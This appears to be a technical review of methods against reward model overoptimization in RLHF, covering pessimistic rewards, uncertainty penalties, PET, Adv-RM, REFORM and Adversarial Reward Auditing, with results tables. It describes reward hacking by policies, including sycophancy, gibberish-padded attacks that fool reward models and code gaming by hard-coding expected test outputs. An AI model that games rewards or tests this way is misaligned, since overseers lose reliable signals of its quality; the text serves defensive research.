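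$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which shifts weight to the lowest scores. The formula approaches the mean reward as β grows, because the penalty for changing the probabilities becomes too large, and approaches the minimum as β goes to zero and the penalty disappears. If the possible rewards are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with λ set to $1/(2\beta)$.

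The optimal policy given earlier multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\tilde r$ is the reward, that multiplier becomes the harmonic mean of the multipliers that the individual scorers would give. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest values, so one low score can keep a response's probability low.

The table shows the results of applying the exact formula and the variance shortcut to two responses from the last section. The exploit had four scores of 3.5 and one of −2, and the unusual good answer had scores of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. An ordinary answer that every scorer gives 1.2 stays at 1.2 throughout. The shortcut uses the sample variance, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by 4 instead of 5.

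| β | Exploit, exact | Good answer, exact | Exploit, shortcut | Good answer, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| 1 | −0.41 | 1.76 | −0.63 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | 1.16 | −27.85 | −1.13 |

With β = 10 there is too little pessimism, so the exploit scores highest. With β = 1 the good answer does. At β = 0.1 the exact formula gives the good answer about 1.16, just below the ordinary answer, while the shortcut gives it about −1.1. No scorer rated it below 1, so no reweighting of the five scores could produce an average that low, and the shortcut's penalty is larger than even an unlimited adversary could impose. The shortcut rejects the good answer in favour of the ordinary one whenever β is below about 0.39, while the exact formula does so only below about 0.13.

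The paper nevertheless recommends the shortcut for small ensembles, because five scores give little information about the shape of a distribution, and even the variance estimated from them has a relative error of about 71%. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, but its result can't fall below that score. Since many RLHF runs use a β of 0.2 or less, the exact formula looks like the safer default.

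Setting λ to $1/(2\beta)$ also means that the uncertainty penalty grows as the KL penalty weakens. λ is 0.5 when β is 1, 5 when β is 0.1 and 50 when β is 0.01. It makes sense to penalize uncertainty more when a weak KL penalty gives the policy more room to exploit errors. But the two coefficients serve different purposes, and the paper allows the adversary's β to be a multiple of the policy's.

The default weight also requires a calibrated variance, one that matches the actual size of the errors. If an ensemble understates its errors by half, its variance and the penalty are both a quarter of what they should be. Training on binary labels makes calibration worse, because a response that 51% of people prefer gets the same label as one that 99% prefer. The paper suggests training on graded preferences with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of each predicted probability.

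The reason to penalize uncertain rewards is the assumption that the policy will find and exploit errors. The algebra alone doesn't require a penalty. Averaging over the uncertain reward, instead of assuming an adversary chooses it, gives $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain responses.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-512

*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty with a small network instead of an ensemble. The network learns from the policy's responses to training problems to predict the reward model's internal state after its tenth layer. It predicts well only on text like its training examples, so its squared error serves as $u$. Training the network requires prompts but no preference labels, and computing $u$ takes roughly as much compute as computing the score.

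In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 candidate answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers put the scores and uncertainties on a common scale and varied the weight on uncertainty from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the uncertainty. As a control, they trained the small network to imitate a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model. Final accuracy is the accuracy with 512 candidates.

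| Weight | Peak, reward model features | Peak, random features | Final, reward model features | Final, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

With the better signal, a penalty weight of 0.8 raised final accuracy by 9.8 points and peak accuracy by 3.2 points. Peak accuracy is the fairer comparison. The penalty had almost no downside here, probably because a correct answer to a school mathematics problem tends to look ordinary. In offline reinforcement learning terms, the data covered the best responses well.

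With random features, which give a poor uncertainty signal, final accuracy still rose by 3.7 points at a penalty weight of 0.8, but peak accuracy fell steadily as the weight increased, to 77.0% at full weight. A developer who looked only at the results with 512 candidates would have concluded that this penalty worked.

More accurate predictors were slightly worse detectors. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's internal state with about half the error of smaller ones, but their peak accuracy was about 80%, compared with 82% to 83% for the smaller networks. A network that is too good at prediction also has low error on unfamiliar text, so the error can no longer be used to identify that text.

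The researchers then used the same predictor, trained only on GSM8K, on harder tasks. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers many kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives peak accuracy followed by final accuracy.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
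| Uncertainty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On both harder tasks, dropping the reward model worked best. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time. The penalty recovered some of the lost accuracy, but ignoring the reward model avoided the loss entirely. Pessimism can't make a reward model useful on a task where it tends to score wrong answers above correct ones. A developer should therefore always test full weight, and replace the reward model for any task where full weight performs best.

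These results don't show that familiar answers are better in general. The prompts required a particular format for the final answer, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that didn't follow it. In one case, the answer it ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and badly formatted, and the penalty moved it to 996th. According to the paper, some of the benefit on easy problems comes from filtering out badly formatted answers. A program that checks the format would filter them out with almost no compute, so it should be included as a baseline.

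The paper's theorem also leaves out the main drawback of pessimism, because it assumes that true quality depends only on familiar features of a response and that unfamiliar ones add no value. Under that assumption, the pessimistic rule beats plain best-of-n once there are enough candidates. Even then, the bound on its loss rises in proportion to λ, which favours the smallest λ that cancels the false reward.

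### Does uncertainty track quality?

A penalty on uncertainty improves selection only if uncertain responses tend to be worse. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between uncertainty and gold score was −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to find exploits.

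Uncertainty thus explained about 0.25% of the variation in quality among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones. The second figure probably overstates how well uncertainty predicts quality. The researchers trained the adversarial policy to maximize the same uncertainty measure, which subtracts a multiple of the second model's score from the first model's. The measure therefore also rises when the second model gives a response a low score, which is itself evidence of low quality.

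Because of the near-zero correlation, the penalty reduces the gain from best-of-n. When scores and quality are normally distributed, that gain is proportional to the correlation between quality and the value used to select responses. Subtracting λ times an unrelated quantity with the same spread as the score divides this correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, so the gain falls by 11% when λ is 0.5 and by 29% when λ is 1. A developer who samples a few ordinary responses would lose this much of the gain and get little protection.

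A penalty that starts only above a threshold would avoid most of it. For example, the developer could set the threshold well above the uncertainty's usual range for the reference model and penalize only the excess. Bukharin and colleagues use a similar cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations, but to collect exploits for retraining rather than to penalize the policy.

### Estimating uncertainty with a single reward model

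Many single-model estimates use the reward model's last layer, which turns a list of internal features $e(x,y)$ into a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty as

$$u(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \kappa I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, $b$ sets the overall scale, and κ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. Suppose κ is 1 and every feature vector has length 1. If a response's vector points in the same direction as those of 100 training examples and is orthogonal to the rest, its uncertainty is about $0.1b$, compared with $b$ for a response whose vector is orthogonal to all of them.

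The developer computes $M^{-1}$ once. Each response then takes one matrix multiplication, which is about 17 million multiplications for a layer with 4,096 features. That is less than 1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process one token, so this estimate adds almost nothing to the compute for scoring.

With 7-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, this uncertainty rose during PPO as the gap between the two rewards widened. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and adding two more models didn't help. With human preference data, a policy trained with the last-layer penalty beat plain PPO in 50% of summary comparisons and lost in 30%. On assistant tasks, it won 33.5% and lost 27%. GPT-4 and human labellers judged these comparisons together.

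Zhang and colleagues also found a way to penalize good responses less. An ordinary penalty is based on the worst case for each response separately, even when those worst cases contradict each other. For example, if two responses have opposite features, any error in the last layer that overrates one must underrate the other by the same amount, yet the ordinary penalty lowers the rewards of both. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of last-layer weights that is worst for the policy's responses on average. In this example, the errors cancel and the penalty is zero.

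AdvPO beat the ordinary last-layer penalty by 67% to 30% on summaries and by 36% to 24.5% on assistant tasks. Some of that advantage came from comparing the policy's responses with known good ones, which keeps the method from becoming too pessimistic. Without these reference responses, AdvPO lost to the full version by 17% to 74% on summaries. Plain PPO with the same reference responses lost to full AdvPO by 39% to 55%, so good references seem to have mattered more on summaries than the choice of penalty.

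A Bayesian last layer replaces the layer's single set of weights with a normal distribution over weights, which gives every response a mean and a variance. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, this takes one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication, and the normal distribution makes the variance formula exact. A quantile reward model instead learns the whole range of plausible rewards, and the policy is trained on a low quantile. Unlike a normal distribution, this model can represent a response that is probably excellent but possibly terrible. The choice of quantile replaces λ. For the exploit with four scores of 3.5 and one of −2, the 10th percentile reflects the low score but the 30th does not.

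Last-layer estimates measure only the uncertainty from limited data, and they assume that the features are adequate and the labels are unbiased. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derive a formal confidence interval of this kind that also accounts for differences in labeller reliability. They trained a reward model on about 42,000 human comparisons and used the interval's lower bound to select responses in best-of-n sampling. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the results.

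Pessimism raised the judge's score in 17 of 20 comparisons across four versions of best-of-n and five sample sizes. For plain best-of-n, the gains were only 0.7% to 2.2%. The pessimistic version also overoptimized. Its score fell from 300 at n = 40 to 250 at n = 128, almost as much as the plain version's. One would expect this if most of the error came from biases that more data of the same kind would not remove.

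*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* changes the reward model's features. Its reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through an information bottleneck, a small noisy layer trained to keep what predicts preferences and discard everything else. Responses that exploit the reward model then lie far from the reference model's usual responses. The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.

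The next table compares this new penalty with two alternatives on Llama2-7B, using the same bottleneck reward model throughout. It shows the new penalty's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

| Compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 23 | 1 | 23 |
| KL penalty | 44 | 6 | 22 | 4 |

On harmlessness and safety, the bottleneck penalty clearly helped, and the KL penalty did nearly as well. On helpfulness and general instructions, training without a penalty worked almost as well as the bottleneck penalty, and the KL penalty did far worse. The KL penalty apparently made responses safer by making them less helpful, while the bottleneck penalty made them safer without that loss. To use the bottleneck penalty, developers have to train a new reward model, because the researchers did not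 see exploits stand out in this way with standard ones. The penalty also measures distance from the reference model's responses, so it may still hold back a policy that has learned to answer in a new and better way.

### Building pessimism into the reward model

A developer can also train the reward model to give cautious scores, with no separate estimate of uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET:

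1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference data.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample several responses and find the one that the reward model scores highest.
3. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still predicting the human preferences well. Repeat from step 2 with the adjusted model.
4. Train the policy on the final reward model, with no KL penalty.

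In symbols, step 3 minimizes

$$\big(\text{average score of the selected responses} - \text{average score of the reference responses}\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss. This β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. It limits pessimism, so a smaller value makes the reward model more cautious.

On Reddit summaries, using the PET reward model to pick the best of several responses raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Policies trained with PPO on the PET reward moved far from the starting model but generally performed as well as or better than DPO, χPO and another pessimistic method. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself when the reward model is cautious enough, and a KL penalty would have kept PPO from reaching these policies.

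Fine-tuning with PET takes extra compute because it generates and scores several responses for every prompt. Afterwards there is only one model to run, so scoring takes no longer than before, unlike with an ensemble. The risk is that step 3 lowers the score of the top response whether it is an exploit or an excellent answer. The preference loss protects good answers mainly when they resemble the training data, and Xu and colleagues note that too much pessimism leads the policy to exclude good options during training. Their theoretical guarantee is likewise limited to comparisons with policies that the dataset covers.

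### Tuning the weight and recognizing excess

Theory and experiment both favour the smallest weight that stops overoptimization. Barla and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ensemble size. They train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and favour responses that all of them find likely. The best number of policies is the smallest that still guarantees pessimism, since each additional one leaves less data for the others. A developer can find a suitable weight as follows:

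1. Put scores and uncertainties on a common scale, using responses from the reference model.
2. Try several weights between 0 and 1, including both ends, at the number of samples or the KL divergence planned for actual use.
3. Repeat the best setting with the uncertainties shuffled among the responses to each prompt. If the shuffled penalty works equally well, the benefit comes from weaker selection, and a smaller n would achieve it with less compute.
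4. Choose the smallest weight at which quality no longer falls with further optimization, and check that peak quality has not dropped.

A fall in peak quality is the clearest sign that the penalty is too strong. Final quality can still improve, as it did with the random features, because a heavy penalty weakens optimization of every kind. Another warning sign is a pessimistic reward below the lowest score in the ensemble. In Barla and colleagues' method, an overly conservative setting also slows sampling. The system proposes responses from one policy and accepts only those that the others support, so if the policies agree on a tenth of the probability, it needs about ten attempts per answer.

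During training, developers can watch for signs that the penalty weight is too low. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tracks the share of responses whose Mahalanobis distance is so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time under the reference model. A rising share suggests that the policy is finding exploits, so the developer should raise the weight or stop early. A low share doesn't show that the weight is right, because a penalty that blocks all improvement would also keep the share low.

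The most direct way to check the penalty is to read the responses that score highest for their prompt before it is applied but not after. If most are exploits, the penalty is working as intended. If many are good, lowering the weight would restore some of them to first place, but it would also restore exploits with similar uncertainty. Labelling these responses and retraining the reward model on them is the better remedy, because it reduces the model's uncertainty about good answers, which changing the weight cannot do.

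## Training the reward model on its own exploits

Adversarial training retrains a reward model on exploits labelled as rejected. This corrects the model's errors instead of limiting how far the policy can exploit those errors. The retrained model needs no extra compute to score a response. Labelling is the difficult part, because having people read every suspicious response would be slow and expensive. Most methods therefore label responses automatically, and how much good behaviour they suppress depends largely on how often those labels are wrong.

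### How Adv-RM finds and uses exploits

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, trains a language model to attack the reward model. It needs two reward models: the target and a comparison model, both scaled so that ordinary responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It runs as follows:

1. Start from an ordinary assistant, in this case Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Use reinforcement learning to train it to write responses that the target scores above its average for the prompt and the comparison model scores as low as possible.
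2. Keep a response only if the target's score is above that average and the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.
3. Pair each attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt, taken from those that the target scores above average. Label the ordinary response as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
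5. Attack the new model and repeat the process once. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so the researchers stopped there.

For responses above the target's average, the attacking policy's reward is $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the comparison model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response with $r_1 = 3$ and $r_2 = 1$ gets a reward of −7, while one with $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = -2$ gets 20.5. The large weight steers the search away from responses that both models score well but to different degrees. Responses below the target's average always get a lower reward than those above it.

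Each of these choices raised the attack's success rate. The researchers tested the attack on an 8-billion-parameter target, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. They counted an attack as successful if the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below an ordinary response. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. The rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and 0% without the threshold on the target's score.

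### How often the attacks fooled leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models of the time. Here an attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. As a baseline, the last column gives the success rate of responses from a policy simply trained for too long against the same target.

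| Target | Attack, judged by people | Attack, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Attack, judged by Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The judges disagree most about the 70-billion-parameter reward model. People counted 83% of the attacks on it as successful, while Llama 405B counted only 24%. These attacks often put gibberish in the middle of a long text, which a language model may penalize less than a person would. Llama 405B also comes from the same family as the reward model, so it may share some of its weaknesses. Llama 405B's figure is also lower because an LLM judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded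 that this reward model was fairly robust.

The human figures are imprecise because four annotators judged only about 50 pairs per method. But they suggest that people did not find the adversarial response worse in about 17% of pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model and 21% for the largest one. Adv-RM would have labelled those adversarial responses as rejected.

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. Some transferred weakly to Skywork, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. A developer therefore can't harden a new reward model just by reusing exploits found in another. The researchers retrained only 8-billion-parameter reward models, so the results don't show how much the three larger ones would have improved.

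### More useful training steps, but little gain in peak quality

Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the retrained reward models to see whether hardening improved the policy. In the gold-reward-model experiment, Adv-RM did as well as or better than an ordinary reward model, two kinds of ensemble and a form of data augmentation that takes less compute. It raised peak quality only slightly, and most of the benefit came from a much smaller drop in quality afterwards. With human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

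In the gold-model experiment, output quality with the ordinary reward model peaked after only about 50 steps, so infrequent checks could easily miss the peak. A developer who saves checkpoints often and can judge them reliably would gain little from Adv-RM.

Standard RLHF took 224 GPU-hours on A100s, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours to train the attacking policy and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times the original. This total doesn't appear to include training the comparison model, which would add about 32 hours. The extra compute goes into training the reward model, so it matters less to a developer who will use that model for many policies. No baseline used the same compute to train a larger reward model, so the experiments don't show that Adv-RM is the best use of that compute.

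Policies were best when the reward model's training data included about 1,000 adversarial examples, and adding more made them worse. The researchers suggest that the examples are too alike, which leads the reward model to overfit. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever works, so several thousand attacks may contain only a few different exploits. A more varied search might make a larger set useful, but the experiments don't test this.

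### How good novelty could end up labelled as bad

Adv-RM treats a response as bad if it is unfamiliar and the target reward model and a comparison model strongly disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by noting that such responses differ greatly from the expert ones in the preference data. This is reasonable for random departures from normal text, most of which are nonsense. But the models may disagree either because the target overrates a bad response or because the comparison model underrates a good one, and Adv-RM treats both cases as the target's mistake.

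Suppose a prompt asks for a proof of a false statement. Most responses attempt the proof, but one gives a counterexample. The target model scores the counterexample slightly above average. The comparison model scores it very low, because responses that didn't do what was asked were usually rejected in its training data. Adv-RM would then label the counterexample as rejected and a flawed proof as preferred.

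A few such errors could have a large effect. Suppose that 17% of the attacks are better than the ordinary responses paired with them, and that the reward model can't distinguish them from the rest. Adv-RM labels every attack as rejected, so the Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs keeps falling as the attacks' scores drop below those of the ordinary responses. With correct labels, the loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log(0.83/0.17)$, or about 1.6 points. Even that smaller gap would make every attack, good or bad, about 5 times less likely under the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective at β = 1, and nearly 8 million times less likely at β = 0.1. These assumptions are close to a worst case, because people could also call two responses equally good, and the original preference data may teach the reward model some of the difference.

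The attack's design makes such mistakes less common. With λ = 10, a response passes the filter only if the comparison model scores it nearly two standard deviations below average, and few good answers should score that badly. The attacking policy in these experiments was also a fairly small model trained to find text with low scores, so it was unlikely to write very good answers. The risk should grow if developers use a stronger attacker with a weaker comparison model, since the attacker could then write good answers that the comparison model scores badly.

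Reward models make more mistakes about competent but unfamiliar answers. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on new prompts, with responses from either the 17 language models that had supplied the training data or four others. Agreement with a gold model's rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.705 for the 17 familiar models and 0.587 for the other four. Those four were ordinary assistants, including versions of Gemma and Mistral, so a reward model can be wrong about text simply because its style is new.

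Average judge scores are unlikely to show whether Adv-RM suppresses good but unusual answers, because an 8-billion-parameter policy rarely produces them. The most direct test would be to have people label the 1,000 or so adversarial pairs without knowing which response was the attack. The developer could then train one reward model on the human labels and another on the automatic ones. If the human labels led to better policies, the difference in quality would measure the harm done by Adv-RM's assumption. Labelling 1,000 pairs is affordable next to the nearly 65,000 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

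Another test would use good but unusual answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems by uncommon methods. The developer would check how often the reward model scores them above ordinary incorrect answers, before and after hardening. If accuracy fell on these comparisons but stayed the same on ordinary held-out pairs, hardening would have taught the reward model to penalize unusual answers.

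The same answers could serve as training data. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues address a related problem in safety training by retraining a reward model on harmful responses together with data meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They then measure such refusals in the finished policy. The equivalent for Adv-RM would be to add good unfamiliar answers labelled as preferred.

### REFORM: searching for underrated answers too

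REFORM looks for good responses that the reward model underrates as well as bad ones that it overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to guide the search:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are those that the reward model orders correctly with the most confidence.
2. To find underrated good responses, start with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, consider its five most likely next tokens and favour those that lower the reward model's score, while keeping the text reasonably fluent.
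3. To find overrated bad responses, do the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences, favouring tokens that raise the score.
4. Keep a new response if the reward model scores it on the wrong side of the other response in the original pair. Add the corrected pair to the data and train a new reward model from scratch.

This search needs no comparison model or reinforcement learning, but it needs a score for every candidate token, which comes to 1,000 scores for a 200-token response. It adds little data, increasing one of the two training sets from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

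Tests of REFORM on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers measured how much preference accuracy fell when responses were padded, harmful words were capitalized or misspelled, or harmful phrases were repeated. REFORM improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45%. In the Mistral 7B experiments, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so changes this small could be due to chance.

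Those small losses depended on retraining from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing reward model on only the new pairs to save compute, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a term that kept the model's internal state close to the original raised accuracy only to 52.3%. Fine-tuning on exploits alone can therefore leave a reward model almost unable to judge ordinary answers.

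Policies trained with REFORM were as harmless as those trained with the original reward model, or slightly more so, under best-of-16, PPO and DPO. But the harmlessness scale ran from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for fulfilling a harmful request, so a policy that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The REFORM policies' text was about as readable, though their answers varied slightly less in meaning under PPO and DPO. The PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether REFORM prevents a decline in long training.

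The method could therefore mistake a correct low score for an error, and the results wouldn't show it. In one example from the paper, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The search produced a rambling refusal, which the method counted as a good response because it came from the policy trained to write preferred ones. Retraining on that pair teaches the reward model to score the refusal above an answer suggesting dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins. That answer isn't ideal, but a harmless prank doesn't call for a refusal. Searching in both directions gives the reward model examples of underrated answers, but their labels still depend on an assumption about which policy writes good answers. Pathmanathan and Huang note that developers could have people label the new pairs instead.

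### Adversarial Reward Auditing: reducing rewards during RLHF

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector to recognize exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector and an attacking policy against each other. The attacker tries to earn high scores without being detected. The detector reads the reward model's internal state for a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine.

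The detector learns to treat preferred responses from the human data as genuine and the attacker's outputs as exploits. Some of the attacker's outputs may be good, so the method selects only those that score well above the preferred response and whose internal state differs from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. It judges whether the direction is unusual by comparing it with the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one.

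During RLHF, the policy's reward becomes

$$r_\theta(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma$$

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, a response that the detector considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one at 20% keeps 4%. The scores have to be positive for this to work, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy gives in when a user disagrees with a correct answer. Code gaming means passing tests by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The coding score is the share of problems solved at the first attempt on held-out tests.

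| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the attacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
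| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The detector reduced both kinds of exploit the most and kept nearly all the helpfulness of plain PPO. Retraining the reward model on the same attacker's outputs left more sycophancy than the detector did and lowered helpfulness by 8.8 points relative to plain PPO, so the detector's advantage does not come only from a better attacker. Beigi and colleagues were testing their own method, though, and may have tuned it more carefully than the baselines.

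Adv-RM also looks worse in the table than in its own paper. It lowered helpfulness by 6.4 points compared with plain PPO. But in the same experiment, GPT-4o preferred the Adv-RM policy to the starting model 66.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for plain PPO. Some of plain PPO's apparent helpfulness may come from agreeing with users, which would explain why the two measures rank the methods differently.

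The detector wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses in the sycophancy test, 4.4% in a test of excessive length and 5.6% in the coding test. It missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. At the sycophancy test's error rates, about 88% of flagged responses are genuine if 1% of all responses are exploits. That share falls to about 17% if exploits make up 26% of responses, a level that suspected exploits reached in the sycophancy experiment. The detector therefore does the most harm relative to its benefit early in training, before the policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

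In addition to raising false alarms, the method reduced the rewards of genuine responses unevenly enough to change their ranking. On average, genuine responses kept 79% to 82% of their reward, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. The rank correlation between the genuine responses' original and reduced rewards was only 0.58 for sycophancy, 0.72 for length and 0.75 for coding. Some of that reordering may correct the reward model's mistakes, but some probably adds noise to the choice between good answers.

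The false alarm rates above probably understate how often the detector would reject genuine responses in general use. Beigi and colleagues report that, for sycophancy, the detector ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit 82% of the time. The error rates above would imply at least 85% on the same responses, so they must come from an easier set. The main detection test also took its 500 genuine responses from the preference data. It is therefore weak evidence of how the detector treats good answers that a policy invents during training, which is where the problem of rejected novelty would appear. The researchers also ran a harder test in which genuine responses differed from the usual preferred direction and exploits followed it. The detector's average ranking accuracy fell only from 82% to 79%, which suggests that it can handle one kind of unusual answer.

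Stronger settings eventually reduced output quality. The best γ was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for coding, and higher values suppressed good behaviour along with exploits. Doubling the attacker's incentive to evade the detector lowered sycophancy slightly, from 36.4% to 34.9%, but also lowered helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9 and the coding score from 38.4% to 35.8%.

A detector works best on the exploits it was trained to find. One trained on sycophancy cut responses in the length test from 347 tokens to 178, but it reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for a detector trained on coding. A developer who doesn't know which exploits to expect would need to train the detector on several tasks.

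Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The A40 is slower than the A100 used for Adv-RM, so the two methods' totals aren't directly comparable. The detector adds little compute during RLHF because it has at most 50 million parameters and uses an internal state that the reward model has already computed. Without access to that state, it can't work with reward models available only through an interface that returns scores.

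### Cheaper changes to the loss and the scoring layer

Hong and colleagues change only the training loss. They add a penalty that pulls the average score in each training batch towards zero:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss and $B$ is the batch of pairs. The method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, needs no new data and almost no compute. It is meant to prevent extreme scores, which the researchers link to poor results on unfamiliar text. But the formula doesn't penalize extreme scores directly, since scores of 10 and −10 sum to zero and add no penalty. In the experiments, the internal states that determine the scores still varied less in size, so the method may work for a reason other than the one the paper gives.

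The hardened reward model led to better policies in an experiment with a gold reward model, where gold reward rose throughout training instead of stalling in the second half as it did with an ordinary reward model. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, while average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337.

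On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference accuracy, a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 raised accuracy on hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Hong and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 for training policies, which gave 52.1% on hard pairs and 85.0% on easy ones. They consider this a good trade-off because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts policy quality, while accuracy on easy pairs barely does.

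Not every reward model benefits from centring scores. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on a reward model for images and text, applying it to each pair instead of the whole batch, but left it out of the final recipe. Because the penalty is easy to try, a developer can compare a few penalty weights, including zero.

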